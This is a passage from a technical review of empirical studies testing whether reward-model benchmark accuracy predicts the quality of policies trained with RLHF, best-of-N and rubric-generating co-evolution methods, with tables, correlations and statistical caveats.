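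There are two reasons to doubt that moderate accuracy is itself an advantage. First, the models that judged the policies were only 70% accurate on relevance, 78% on factuality and 71% on completeness, hardly better than the best proxies. A policy would not have scored higher for improvements these models missed. Second, only one reward model can be the most accurate and many are in the middle of the range, so even if accuracy made no difference, the best policy would usually come from a moderately accurate model by chance.

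Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting. But they found that, for relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one. This was not true for factuality. Later work has focused on variance rather than overfitting. It keeps the finding that a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy, but drops the idea that a moderate level of accuracy is ideal.

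### Separating variance from accuracy

Most reward models differ in many ways, so you can't tell from comparing them which property matters. Razin and colleagues therefore built their own. They treated ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward and trained five proxies on preferences that it labeled. The proxies differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself, a version of Pythia-2.8B, and how many came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with responses from other models. They made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that differences in variance wouldn't just reflect different units.

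| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

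Of the five proxies, the most accurate on UltraFeedback responses was the least accurate on the policy's own responses. A benchmark made of other models' responses would have ranked it first. Razin and colleagues found that reward models accurate only on other models' responses trained poor policies and tended to cause overoptimization.

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did, as the paper's theorem predicts. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one proxy raised the true reward more than ArmoRM did, even though ArmoRM defined the true reward. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell.

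Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of reward variance and accuracy on both kinds of response predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

The experiment compared only six proxy rewards, and the negative correlations depend heavily on one of them, the squeezed reward, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. The other five rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so they can't show which of the two helped. The squeezed reward separates the two because it ranks responses as ArmoRM does but with lower variance, and ArmoRM trained the policy faster. This is good evidence that variance affects training speed, but we can't tell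 from this experiment how often differences in variance determine which real reward model works better.

Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies on four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, gave every policy the highest reward variance and the largest gain in proxy reward. Because it was inaccurate, it did not give the largest gain in true reward, so choosing a reward model by variance alone would also have been a mistake.

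### Thirteen reward models and four policies

In the most extensive test of this kind, Shang and colleagues trained four policies with each of 13 public reward models, with three runs for each combination, and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 30.6 to 84.1. The policies were trained with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline for each response. Each policy trained on about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts, and they measured the gain in true reward on 500 of them. Gains on test prompts were nearly identical.

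They compared ordinary accuracy with the harm-aware accuracy that they derived from their theory of reward errors. In the notation used earlier for ranking accuracy, it is

harm-aware accuracy = (1/M) Σ_m 1[ r(x_m, y) < max{ r(x_m, y_m⁺), V(x_m) } for every y in Y_m⁻ ]

where V(x_m) is the average reward of the starting policy's own responses to the prompt, which Shang and colleagues estimated from ten samples. If V(x_m) were left out, this would be ordinary accuracy. With it, an item also counts as correct if every worse response scores below the policy's average. Suppose a reward model gives the better response 0.2 and the worse one 0.3. This is an error if the policy's responses average 0.1, but it doesn't count as one if they average 0.5. The measure can be too lenient, since in the second case training would also tend to push the policy away from the better response.

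The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the average gain in true reward. The figures are recalculated from the study's published averages and rounded to one decimal place.

| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
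| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly improved the prediction only for the two Llama policies. Shang and colleagues report that no correlation on the training prompts reached 0.4. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, harm-aware accuracy is almost identical to ordinary accuracy because the worse responses in the data nearly always scored above this policy's average. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help, so errors on improbable responses probably aren't the main reason accuracy predicts so poorly here.

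Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted policy quality much less well than accuracy on the training prompts, and for OLMo-2-1B-SFT it ranked the reward models in almost the reverse order. For this comparison, Shang and colleagues relabeled the benchmark with ArmoRM's preferences and left out the Ties domain, so disagreement about which responses are better can't explain the result. The official scores, available for 11 of the 13 reward models, give similar correlations: −0.4, −0.4, −0.9 and 0.3. They attribute the poor prediction to the difference between the benchmark's prompts and those used in training.

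A correlation doesn't show how much a bad choice costs. If most reward models train almost equally good policies, ranking them wrongly does little harm. Shang and colleagues therefore also calculate the regret of choosing a reward model:

regret = 100 × (R_best − R_chosen) / R_best

R_best is the largest gain in true reward from any of the 13 reward models, and R_chosen is the gain from the one that a given measure ranks first. (Regret in the theoretical work compares a policy with the best achievable policy, whereas here it compares it only with the best of those trained.) The published averages give these values:

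| Way of choosing the reward model | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on training prompts | 26% | 18% | 16% | 3% |
| Highest harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | 0% | 0% | 22% | 3% |
| Highest official RewardBench 2 score | 36% | 21% | 24% | 3% |

A developer who chose the top reward model on RewardBench 2 would therefore have lost between 3% and 36% of the available gain. The choice hardly mattered for Qwen, since 12 of the 13 reward models raised its true reward by 2.0 to 2.3.

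The exception was internlm2-1_8b-reward, which lowered Qwen's true reward by about 1.0 and the smaller Llama policy's by 1.9, but was the best of all 13 reward models for OLMo. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 83%, the sixth highest, which didn't predict either result. Its RewardBench 2 score of 39.0 was the second lowest, which was some sign that it might do harm. But RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest score, 30.6, and trained the second-best policy from both OLMo and the larger Llama. A low benchmark score may be a reason to test a reward model carefully before a long run, but on this evidence it isn't enough to reject one.

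### Dependence on the simulated truth

These experiments show that changing the reward changes the policy. Whether they also show which property of the reward is responsible depends on what the researchers varied. Flipping labels changes accuracy and squeezing scores changes variance, so both are close to controlled experiments on one property. The 13 public reward models differ in training data, size and much else, so correlations across them don't reveal causes. Accuracy may have predicted policy quality better in the work of Wen and colleagues because their reward models differed mainly in the amount of random label noise, whereas public reward models can be equally accurate but make quite different errors.

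A more serious problem is that the simulated true reward comes from another reward model, which, like the judge behind a win rate, may share the proxies' faults. The choice of that model can also change the conclusion. In a further experiment with the smaller Llama policy, Shang and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the true reward model. The rank correlation with the gain in true reward, calculated from their published averages, rose from −0.1 to 0.8 for accuracy on the training prompts and from 0.4 to 0.9 for harm-aware accuracy.

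Five of the 13 proxies in that experiment belonged to the same Skywork-V2 family as the new true reward, and they trained the five best policies. With ArmoRM as the true reward, the same five placed fifth to ninth. Reward models from one family probably share many preferences, which would make these proxies both more accurate and better at training policies when the true reward comes from their family. The limit of 0.4 on the correlations therefore applies to the ArmoRM experiments and isn't a general property of accuracy.

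Shang and colleagues also had GPT models compare each trained policy's responses with those of its starting policy. For the larger Llama policy, the reward model that was most accurate on the training prompts produced the lowest win rate (65%), and the least accurate one produced the highest (77%). ArmoRM's peculiarities are therefore less likely to explain the whole result. But the win rates come from a single run per reward model, and the accuracies still depend on ArmoRM's labels.

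On some tasks a program can compute the true reward, so no stand-in is needed. Shang and colleagues used such a task to test their prediction about partial credit. They added two checkable constraints to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint the response met, and the other gave one point only if it met both.

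When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit sometimes led it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding the policy only for meeting both constraints led it to learn both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. For some of these unequal pairs, however, the policy quickly learned both constraints with partial credit and failed without it. When the two constraints were about equally hard at the start, the policy usually learned both with either reward.

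## Studies that compare benchmark scores with trained policies

A simulated true reward makes experiments easier to run, but it can't show whether people prefer the trained policies or whether those policies solve more tasks. A few studies have instead trained policies with several reward models, measured the policies with human votes or task benchmarks, and checked whether the reward models' benchmark scores predicted the results. These studies are small because each policy takes a full training run. The two most detailed used 9 and 17 reward models, all of them scalar models rather than judges with rubrics.

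### Human votes on nine policies

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous models. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each, all from one model.

To test the benchmark, they chose nine popular reward models with high scores on the original RewardBench. Each one scored 16 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The response with the highest score became the preferred one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They then trained the same Llama model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

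−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, π the policy, π₀ its starting version and σ the logistic function. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀. DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The reward model only ranks the responses, and does so before training begins, so the size of the gaps between its scores doesn't affect training.

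For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine policies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models. They cast 12,190 votes, with about 2,000 involving each model.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Accuracy on checkable answers | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
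| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

Arena scores work like Elo scores, so the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means that the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from. Those differences are within the margin of error of about ten points either way, so the well-regarded reward models used to train these four policies produced no detectable improvement.

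Frick and colleagues report a 77% Pearson correlation between PPE and the Arena scores. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line. Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores better than any other type of measure they tried.

They also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models whose responses appear in the benchmark, and compared its ranking with the human one. Agreement between the two rankings had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policy. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models better than any other reward model in the table, yet it had the lowest accuracy on individual votes, and the policy trained with it was no better than the starting model. Ranking models averages over many prompts, so random errors cancel. A reward model can therefore be good at ranking language models but bad at picking the better of two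 responses, which is what DPO needs.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. The experiment put RewardBench at a disadvantage, because all nine reward models had been chosen partly for doing well on it, which left only small differences to detect. PPE had an advantage, because its human votes came from Chatbot Arena, as did the final votes and most of the training prompts. Shang and colleagues likewise found, with a simulated true reward, that accuracy on the training prompts predicted policy quality better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did.

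Frick and colleagues also asked whether a reward model's weakest areas matter more than its average. They converted its scores in six categories, such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics, to a common scale and summarized them by a low, middle or high value instead of the mean. For nearly every measure, the lower values predicted the Arena scores better, and for accuracy the correlation peaked at 0.80. They attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit any area where the reward model is weak. This is plausible, but every measure was compared with the same nine Arena scores, so agreement among the measures adds little evidence.

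### How much nine reward models can show

The usual way to find the uncertainty of a correlation r from n cases is Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ), with a 95% interval of z ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 ± 0.80, which converts to an interval of 0.22 to 0.95 for the correlation. The true relationship could therefore be weak or almost perfect, and the sample is too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.77 from one of 0.80.

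Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the nine reward models as independent when six of them come in pairs from the same developers. In the table, the correlation between accuracy on human votes and Arena score is 0.71, but it drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models. Frick and several of his co-authors also built the Athene models, though this needn't have biased the votes, which were blind.

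Frick and colleagues also searched for the best predictor by calculating dozens of correlations, one for each combination of a measure and a type of prompt. With nine reward models, a correlation needs to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The highest of several dozen will often exceed that by chance, even though the measures overlap, so PPE would probably do somewhat worse than 77% on nine new reward models.

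### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N sampling

The evidence on best-of-N sampling is much firmer. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on prompts from seven task benchmarks. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences.

The average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average score on the seven tasks. With 113 reward models, Fisher's formula gives an interval of 0.82 to 0.91. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger if many of the reward models share a base model or training data.

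The factuality part of RewardBench 2 was the best single predictor of the seven-task average, and the math part predicted results especially well on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+. All parts were worse at predicting results on IFEval and PopQA, a test of factual recall, but results on those two tasks also correlated little with results on the others. The Focus and Ties parts were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tasks tests those skills.

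The link is stronger when the responses to choose from vary in quality. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models as generators but decided against them because too many of the 16 responses were correct. When almost any choice is right, a good reward model can't do much better than a poor one. A saturated rubric causes a similar problem in training.

### RewardBench 2 and PPO

For the second study, Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models, and averaged each policy's results over nine tasks. The starting model scored 54.1.

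| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on data that included Tulu's preference data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, with deliberately flipped preference labels | 3 | 6.1, 22.1, 41.4 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on other preference data | 2 | 65.8, 67.1 | 58.5, 57.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5, 72.1, 72.6 | 56.4, 55.8, 54.5 |

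In the top row, the benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points but the policy scores differ by barely one point, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. Malik and colleagues conclude that the benchmark gives a rough signal for poor reward models but PPO results quickly level off once a reward model is decent.

They also scored the 17 reward models on the best-of-N tasks. The following correlations with RewardBench 2, calculated from their published results, depend heavily on which reward models are included.

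| Reward models included | Number | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All except the one with the lowest score | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| All except the three with flipped labels | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Built on Tulu and trained on Tulu's data, flipped or not | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| The same, without flipped labels | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The top row shows a fairly strong correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results, but most of it comes from one reward model that a developer wouldn't have used anyway. That model scored 6.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and training with it badly damaged the policy. Among reward models that all seem good, which are the ones a developer would actually choose between, the correlation is negative.

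### How the range of reward models changes a correlation

Correlations depend on how different the cases are from each other. If the relationship is a straight line with the same amount of scatter everywhere, and a study covers only part of the range, then the correlation changes from r to

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of benchmark scores in the narrower group divided by that in the wider one. A correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.66 if the spread is halved and to 0.40 if it is quartered. The formula also works in the other direction. Doubling the spread raises a correlation of 0.50 to 0.76, so adding a few terrible reward models to a study makes any benchmark look better.

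Removing the three flipped reward models from the group of 12 reduces the standard deviation from 19.2 to 5.9, so u is 0.31. The formula then predicts a correlation of 0.60 for best-of-N and 0.51 for PPO, while the actual figures are 0.71 and −0.26. The narrower range alone can explain the drop for best-of-N. The drop for PPO is larger than predicted because the relationship isn't a straight line, as policy quality rises steeply among the bad reward models and is flat among the good ones. With nine reward models, the interval around −0.26 runs from −0.79 to 0.49, so we can't conclude that higher scores make policies worse.

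The effect also makes studies harder to compare. PPE's nine reward models all came from near the top of a leaderboard, whereas the 113 in the best-of-N study had a wide range of scores. Correlations of 0.77 and 0.87 from such different groups don't show which benchmark is better.

### Why best-of-N is easier to predict

A reward model picks the best of four responses in RewardBench 2 and the best of 16 in best-of-16 sampling, so the two tasks are almost the same. PPO is less similar because it also depends on the gaps between scores and leads the policy to write new kinds of response.

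Reward model errors also affect best-of-N sampling more directly than PPO. In best-of-N sampling, the final score drops each time the reward model picks a wrong answer over a right one. In PPO, a single misjudged response only slightly changes one of many updates. Random errors partly cancel, so a mediocre reward model can push the policy in much the same direction as a good one. Consistent errors are the exception, because the policy can learn to exploit them.

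Malik and colleagues probably also narrowed the differences by reporting the best PPO checkpoint from several training configurations for each reward model. If a reward model led to early overoptimization, its policy was still scored at its peak. Careful developers work this way too, but it hides one way a better reward model could help. The choice of tasks may hide others, since most of the nine don't test open-ended writing.

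### Reward models from a different family

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and the three best results in best-of-N sampling. In PPO, however, they improved the policy by 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for the nine reward models in the top row of the PPO table. A developer who chose the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score would have missed nearly all of the available gain.

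The cleanest comparison is among reward models trained on the same Tulu preference data with the same learning rate and number of passes. Two built on Tulu scored about 59 and 60 on the benchmark, and their policies scored 60.3 and 59.5. The one built on Llama scored 69.5, but its policy scored only 56.4. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. Training data also mattered, but less. The two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data produced policies one to four points worse than those in the top row.

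"Family" has a narrow meaning here. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in later training. The PPO experiments included no reward model with a different tokenizer, such as one built on Qwen, because that would have been complicated to implement. Such closely related models are surprisingly poorly matched, and the study doesn't explain why. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model or its relatives. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push the policy toward Llama's style without improving its answers, but they didn't test whether this was the cause.

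The effect doesn't appear in every study. In PPE, InternLM2-7B-Reward trained the third-best Llama policy although it belongs to a different family. Some of the best OLMo and Llama policies in the experiments by Shang and colleagues also came from reward models of other families. These two studies used DPO and RLOO instead of PPO, and measured quality with human votes and a simulated true reward. The PPO result comes from three mismatched reward models and one starting policy, so it is a good reason to test a reward model from another lineage before relying on it, but not to rule it out.

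### A prerequisite, and a recipe to copy

Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. Their results clearly support the claim that it isn't sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary comes from three reward models with flipped labels, two of which did worse than guessing. The third scored 41.4, far below the leading models, but still improved its policy by 2.3 points, as much as the best Llama-based reward model did. Shang and colleagues also trained good policies with the low-scoring RM-Gemma-2B. A safer conclusion is that a reward model shouldn't be wrong more often than chance, since no study has established a higher minimum score.

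They advise developers to "take the recipe" of a top-scoring reward model instead of the finished model. This means using the same preference data and training settings but starting from a model in the same lineage as the policy, which should avoid the loss caused by a mismatch.

There is less evidence that a better recipe leads to a better policy. Adding Skywork's preference data to Tulu's raised the benchmark scores of Tulu-based reward models but made no difference to their policies on these nine tasks. With both datasets, the reward models scored 64.9 to 68.5 and their policies scored 59.8 to 60.4. With Tulu's data alone, the reward models scored 60.0 or less and their policies scored 59.5 to 60.7.

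The advice is also hard to follow when the reward comes from a judge. A developer who uses a commercial model as the judge can copy its prompt and rubric but can't rebuild it from the policy's own lineage.

### RMB and RM-Bench

Two other benchmarks from 2024 are presented as predictors of downstream quality, but they use different definitions of it. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected more than 18,000 pairs of responses for *RMB*, covering 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and in a sample, its preferences agreed with those of human annotators on 75% of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs.

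RMB also has a harder test, in which a reward model passes an item only if it ranks the winning response above every losing one. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a judge, got 66% of harmlessness pairs right but passed only 30% of items on the harder test.

Zhou and colleagues report that RMB scores correlate with downstream performance more strongly than RewardBench scores do, and that RMB's harder test predicts it better than simple pairs do. They measure downstream performance by the quality of responses chosen by best-of-N sampling on other benchmarks. They didn't train any policies, so the comparison confirms the strong link between benchmark scores and best-of-N results but doesn't test the weaker link between benchmark scores and the quality of trained policies.

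*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares scores on its benchmark with the performance of policies trained by PPO, and reports a high correlation. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts, and in most domains GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response. Each response has a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. In the hard pairs, the correct response is plainer than the incorrect one.

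In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version with the same error. On hard pairs, even leading reward models averaged 46.6% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Liu and colleagues correlated accuracy on hard chat pairs with the policies' style-adjusted results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts graded by a judge. A benchmark that penalizes a preference for style should correlate well with a measure of quality that also corrects for style. Each of these benchmarks was validated under conditions that resemble its own: PPE with Chatbot Arena users, RMB with best-of-N sampling, and RM-Bench with style control.

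In the PPO study of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues also scored their 17 reward models on RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench, so the benchmarks can be compared on the same policies. For the 14 models without flipped labels, the correlation with PPO results was −0.72 for RM-Bench, −0.81 for the original RewardBench, and −0.72 and −0.29 for the checkable and human-vote halves of PPE. The negative correlations come mostly from the mismatched reward models, which scored well on nearly every benchmark but did poorly in PPO, so a developer wouldn't have caught the problem by switching to another general benchmark.

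### DPO models as reward models

A policy trained with DPO can itself serve as a reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

which is high if training made the response more likely. Liu and colleagues report that DPO models did better on RM-Bench than comparable scalar reward models. Since the reward model and the policy are then the same model, you might expect its accuracy to show how good the policy is.

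The formula shows how a DPO model can improve on either implicit accuracy or win rate while getting worse on the other. Suppose that the preferred and the rejected response each have a probability of 0.10 before training, and 0.05 and 0.01 afterwards. The implicit reward correctly favors the preferred response, because its probability fell less, but the policy now writes that response half as often. A probability of 0.14 has moved to other responses, which could be better or worse than these two. Those other responses can change the win rate, which is measured on what the policy writes, but they don't affect implicit accuracy, which only compares the two responses that someone else selected.

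### Benchmarks from 2026

In their 2026 survey, Pan and colleagues still describe the relationship between reward model accuracy and policy performance as poorly understood. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether reward models can judge responses by an individual user's preferences. To check the benchmark against trained policies, the paper compares the benchmark's ranking of reward models with their ranking after best-of-N sampling and after PPO.

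| Measure of agreement | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The agreement looks excellent when measured by NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of a ranking, but weak when measured by rank correlation. NDCG can be high even for a poor ranking, particularly with few items. One of the two rival benchmarks in the comparison gets an NDCG of 0.66, although its rank correlation with PPO results is only 0.03.

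The published rank correlations are all odd multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the study ranked six reward models. With six models, the 95% interval for the PPO correlation would run from roughly −0.6 to 0.9. *Personalized RewardBench* does better on every measure than the two benchmarks it is compared with, but so few reward models are not enough to show that it predicts policy quality.

*RewardEval*, an ICLR 2026 paper, has almost the same abstract as RewardBench 2, so it is probably the same study under a new name rather than another confirmation.

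The clearest positive result comes from robotics. *RoboReward* (2026) used learned reward models to train simulated robots on three tasks and found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the robot's performance. It measured accuracy by the average size of the model's scoring errors on held-out recordings of robot behavior. Unlike ranking accuracy, this measure reflects the gaps between scores, which policy gradient training uses. That may partly explain the closer link, although there is also much less room to disagree about quality in a robot task with a clear goal than in a conversation.

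## Training a model to write the criteria in alternation with the policy

The reward models in those studies stayed fixed while each policy trained. Since early 2026, several research groups have instead trained a model to write rubrics (the rubric generator) and kept training it as the policy changes, so that its criteria continue to distinguish between the policy's responses. Many papers call this co-evolution. The generator needs its own reward, and the methods differ mainly in how they measure a rubric's quality.

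### EvoLM's two phases

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest schedule, training the policy for 50 steps, then the rubric generator for 50, and repeating this for 1,000 steps in total. A single copy of Qwen3-8B plays both roles, with one prompt for answering questions and another for writing rubrics. Li and colleagues froze the judge, the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, so that any improvement in the reward has to come from the rubrics. The roughly 271,000 training prompts cover chat, mathematics, code and instructions with checkable constraints.

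Each step of a policy phase uses 64 prompts. For each prompt, the model first writes one rubric from the prompt alone, without a reference answer. It then writes eight responses. The judge reads the prompt, the rubric and one response at a time, and returns a score between 0 and 1, which GRPO uses as the reward. If all eight responses to a prompt get the same score, the training program discards that prompt and samples another, until it has 64 prompts that the policy can learn from.

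In a rubric phase, each prompt comes with two responses, one of which counts as better. The model writes eight rubrics, and the judge scores both responses with each rubric. A rubric gets a high reward if the better response scores well above the worse one. GRPO then compares the eight rubrics just as it compares eight responses in a policy phase.

The two roles share weights, so neither is strictly fixed while the other trains. A rubric step also changes the model that answers questions, although answers receive no reward during that step. This seems to have done little harm, since a version with two separate models reached the same average score.

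### The reward for a rubric

For a question q and a rubric r, the reward is

R(r) = 0.7 × [J(q, r, a⁺) − J(q, r, a⁻)] + 0.3 × F(r)

J is the judge's score, a⁺ is the better response and a⁻ the worse one. F is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise. A valid rubric has at least two criteria, each with a description and a positive weight, and the weights add up to about 1.

The reward is based on the score difference (the margin) because a useful rubric helps the judge tell good responses from bad ones. Li and colleagues derive this reward by treating the rubric as a hidden cause of the preference between the two responses. Given a rubric r, the probability that a⁺ wins is σ(J(q, r, a⁺) − J(q, r, a⁻)), where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with judge scores in place of a scalar reward. They train the generator to make the known preference as likely as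 possible, with a KL penalty for moving away from the rubrics it originally wrote, so its reward is log σ of the margin.

In practice they use the margin itself as the reward. Judge scores lie between 0 and 1, so the two rewards behave similarly, but the logarithm increases less when a gap that already has the right sign widens. Raising the margin from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.22 to the logarithm, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.16, whereas the plain margin grows by 0.5 each time.

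Unlike ranking accuracy, the margin gives more reward for a wider gap between the two responses' scores, which should help avoid the slow training that Razin and colleagues attribute to low reward variance. But it also rewards the generator for criteria that separate two equally good responses, so the method depends on pairs in which one response is better.

The reward includes a format term because the generator otherwise writes fewer valid rubrics as training continues. In a run that rewarded the margin alone, the share of valid rubrics fell from more than 85% at the start to 67% by step 1,000. With both terms, 99% were valid.

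### Where the pairs come from

Li and colleagues make the pairs from the policy's own outputs, without human labels, and describe three ways of doing it.

**Temporal contrast** uses the policy's current response as a⁺ and its response to the same question from 20 to 100 policy steps earlier as a⁻. This assumes that the policy has improved since then. Pairs from a shorter interval are harder to tell apart and require finer criteria.

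For an **inferred question** pair, the model guesses which question a response answers, then answers the guessed question. This new answer becomes a⁻ because it may miss the point of the real question. These pairs favor rubrics that check whether a response is relevant.

In a **rubric-conditioned** pair, the model answers once with a rubric in its prompt (a⁺) and once without one (a⁻). A rubric that gives practical guidance should improve the answer.

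The main text of *EVOLM* says that all three methods are active by default, but the appendix says the main run used only temporal contrast. All three methods label a response by how it was made, without checking that a⁺ is actually better.

### One pair through a rubric step

One question in the paper asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The answer is 144, the area of a square with sides of 12. Suppose the policy's current response gives 144 with hardly any explanation. An earlier response uses the formulas correctly and is well explained, but it uses sides of 10 and 14 and gives 140.

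The table shows four candidate rubrics, although EvoLM samples eight. The criteria in the top two rows come from the paper, but the scores are invented for illustration.

| Candidate rubric | Current response | Earlier response | Margin | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general criteria, such as "Correctly calculates the maximum area", each with weight 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.37 | −0.31 |
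| The answer is 144 (0.80), correct use of formulas (0.15), logical explanation (0.05) | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.83 | +1.40 |
| The same three criteria in an invalid format | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.53 | +0.27 |
| Mostly criteria about clear explanation | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.09 | −1.36 |

With the general criteria, the judge has to work out whether 140 is the maximum. A small judge may fail to do this and credit the wrong answer for containing a correct calculation. When the rubric contains the number, the judge only has to look for it. The generator therefore becomes more likely to write rubrics that state the answer.

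A valid format counts as much as a margin of 0.43. In this group, the invalid rubric still beats the valid but vague one because its margin is wider by more than that.

In the next policy phase, a rubric like the one in the second row scores right answers about 0.8 higher than wrong ones. But once the policy answers 144 every time, only 0.20 of the rubric's weight can distinguish its responses, so the rewards become nearly equal. This means a specific rubric can saturate as completely as a vague one.

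### From labels to checkable values

Li and colleagues tracked the generator's rubrics for 100 prompts during the main run.

| | Step 100 | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria per rubric | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Average length of a criterion, in characters | 59 | 84 | 112 |
| Criteria that are only a label | 23.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Criteria with a specific value | 6.9% | 9.6% | 19.3% |
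| Average weight of the heaviest criterion | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

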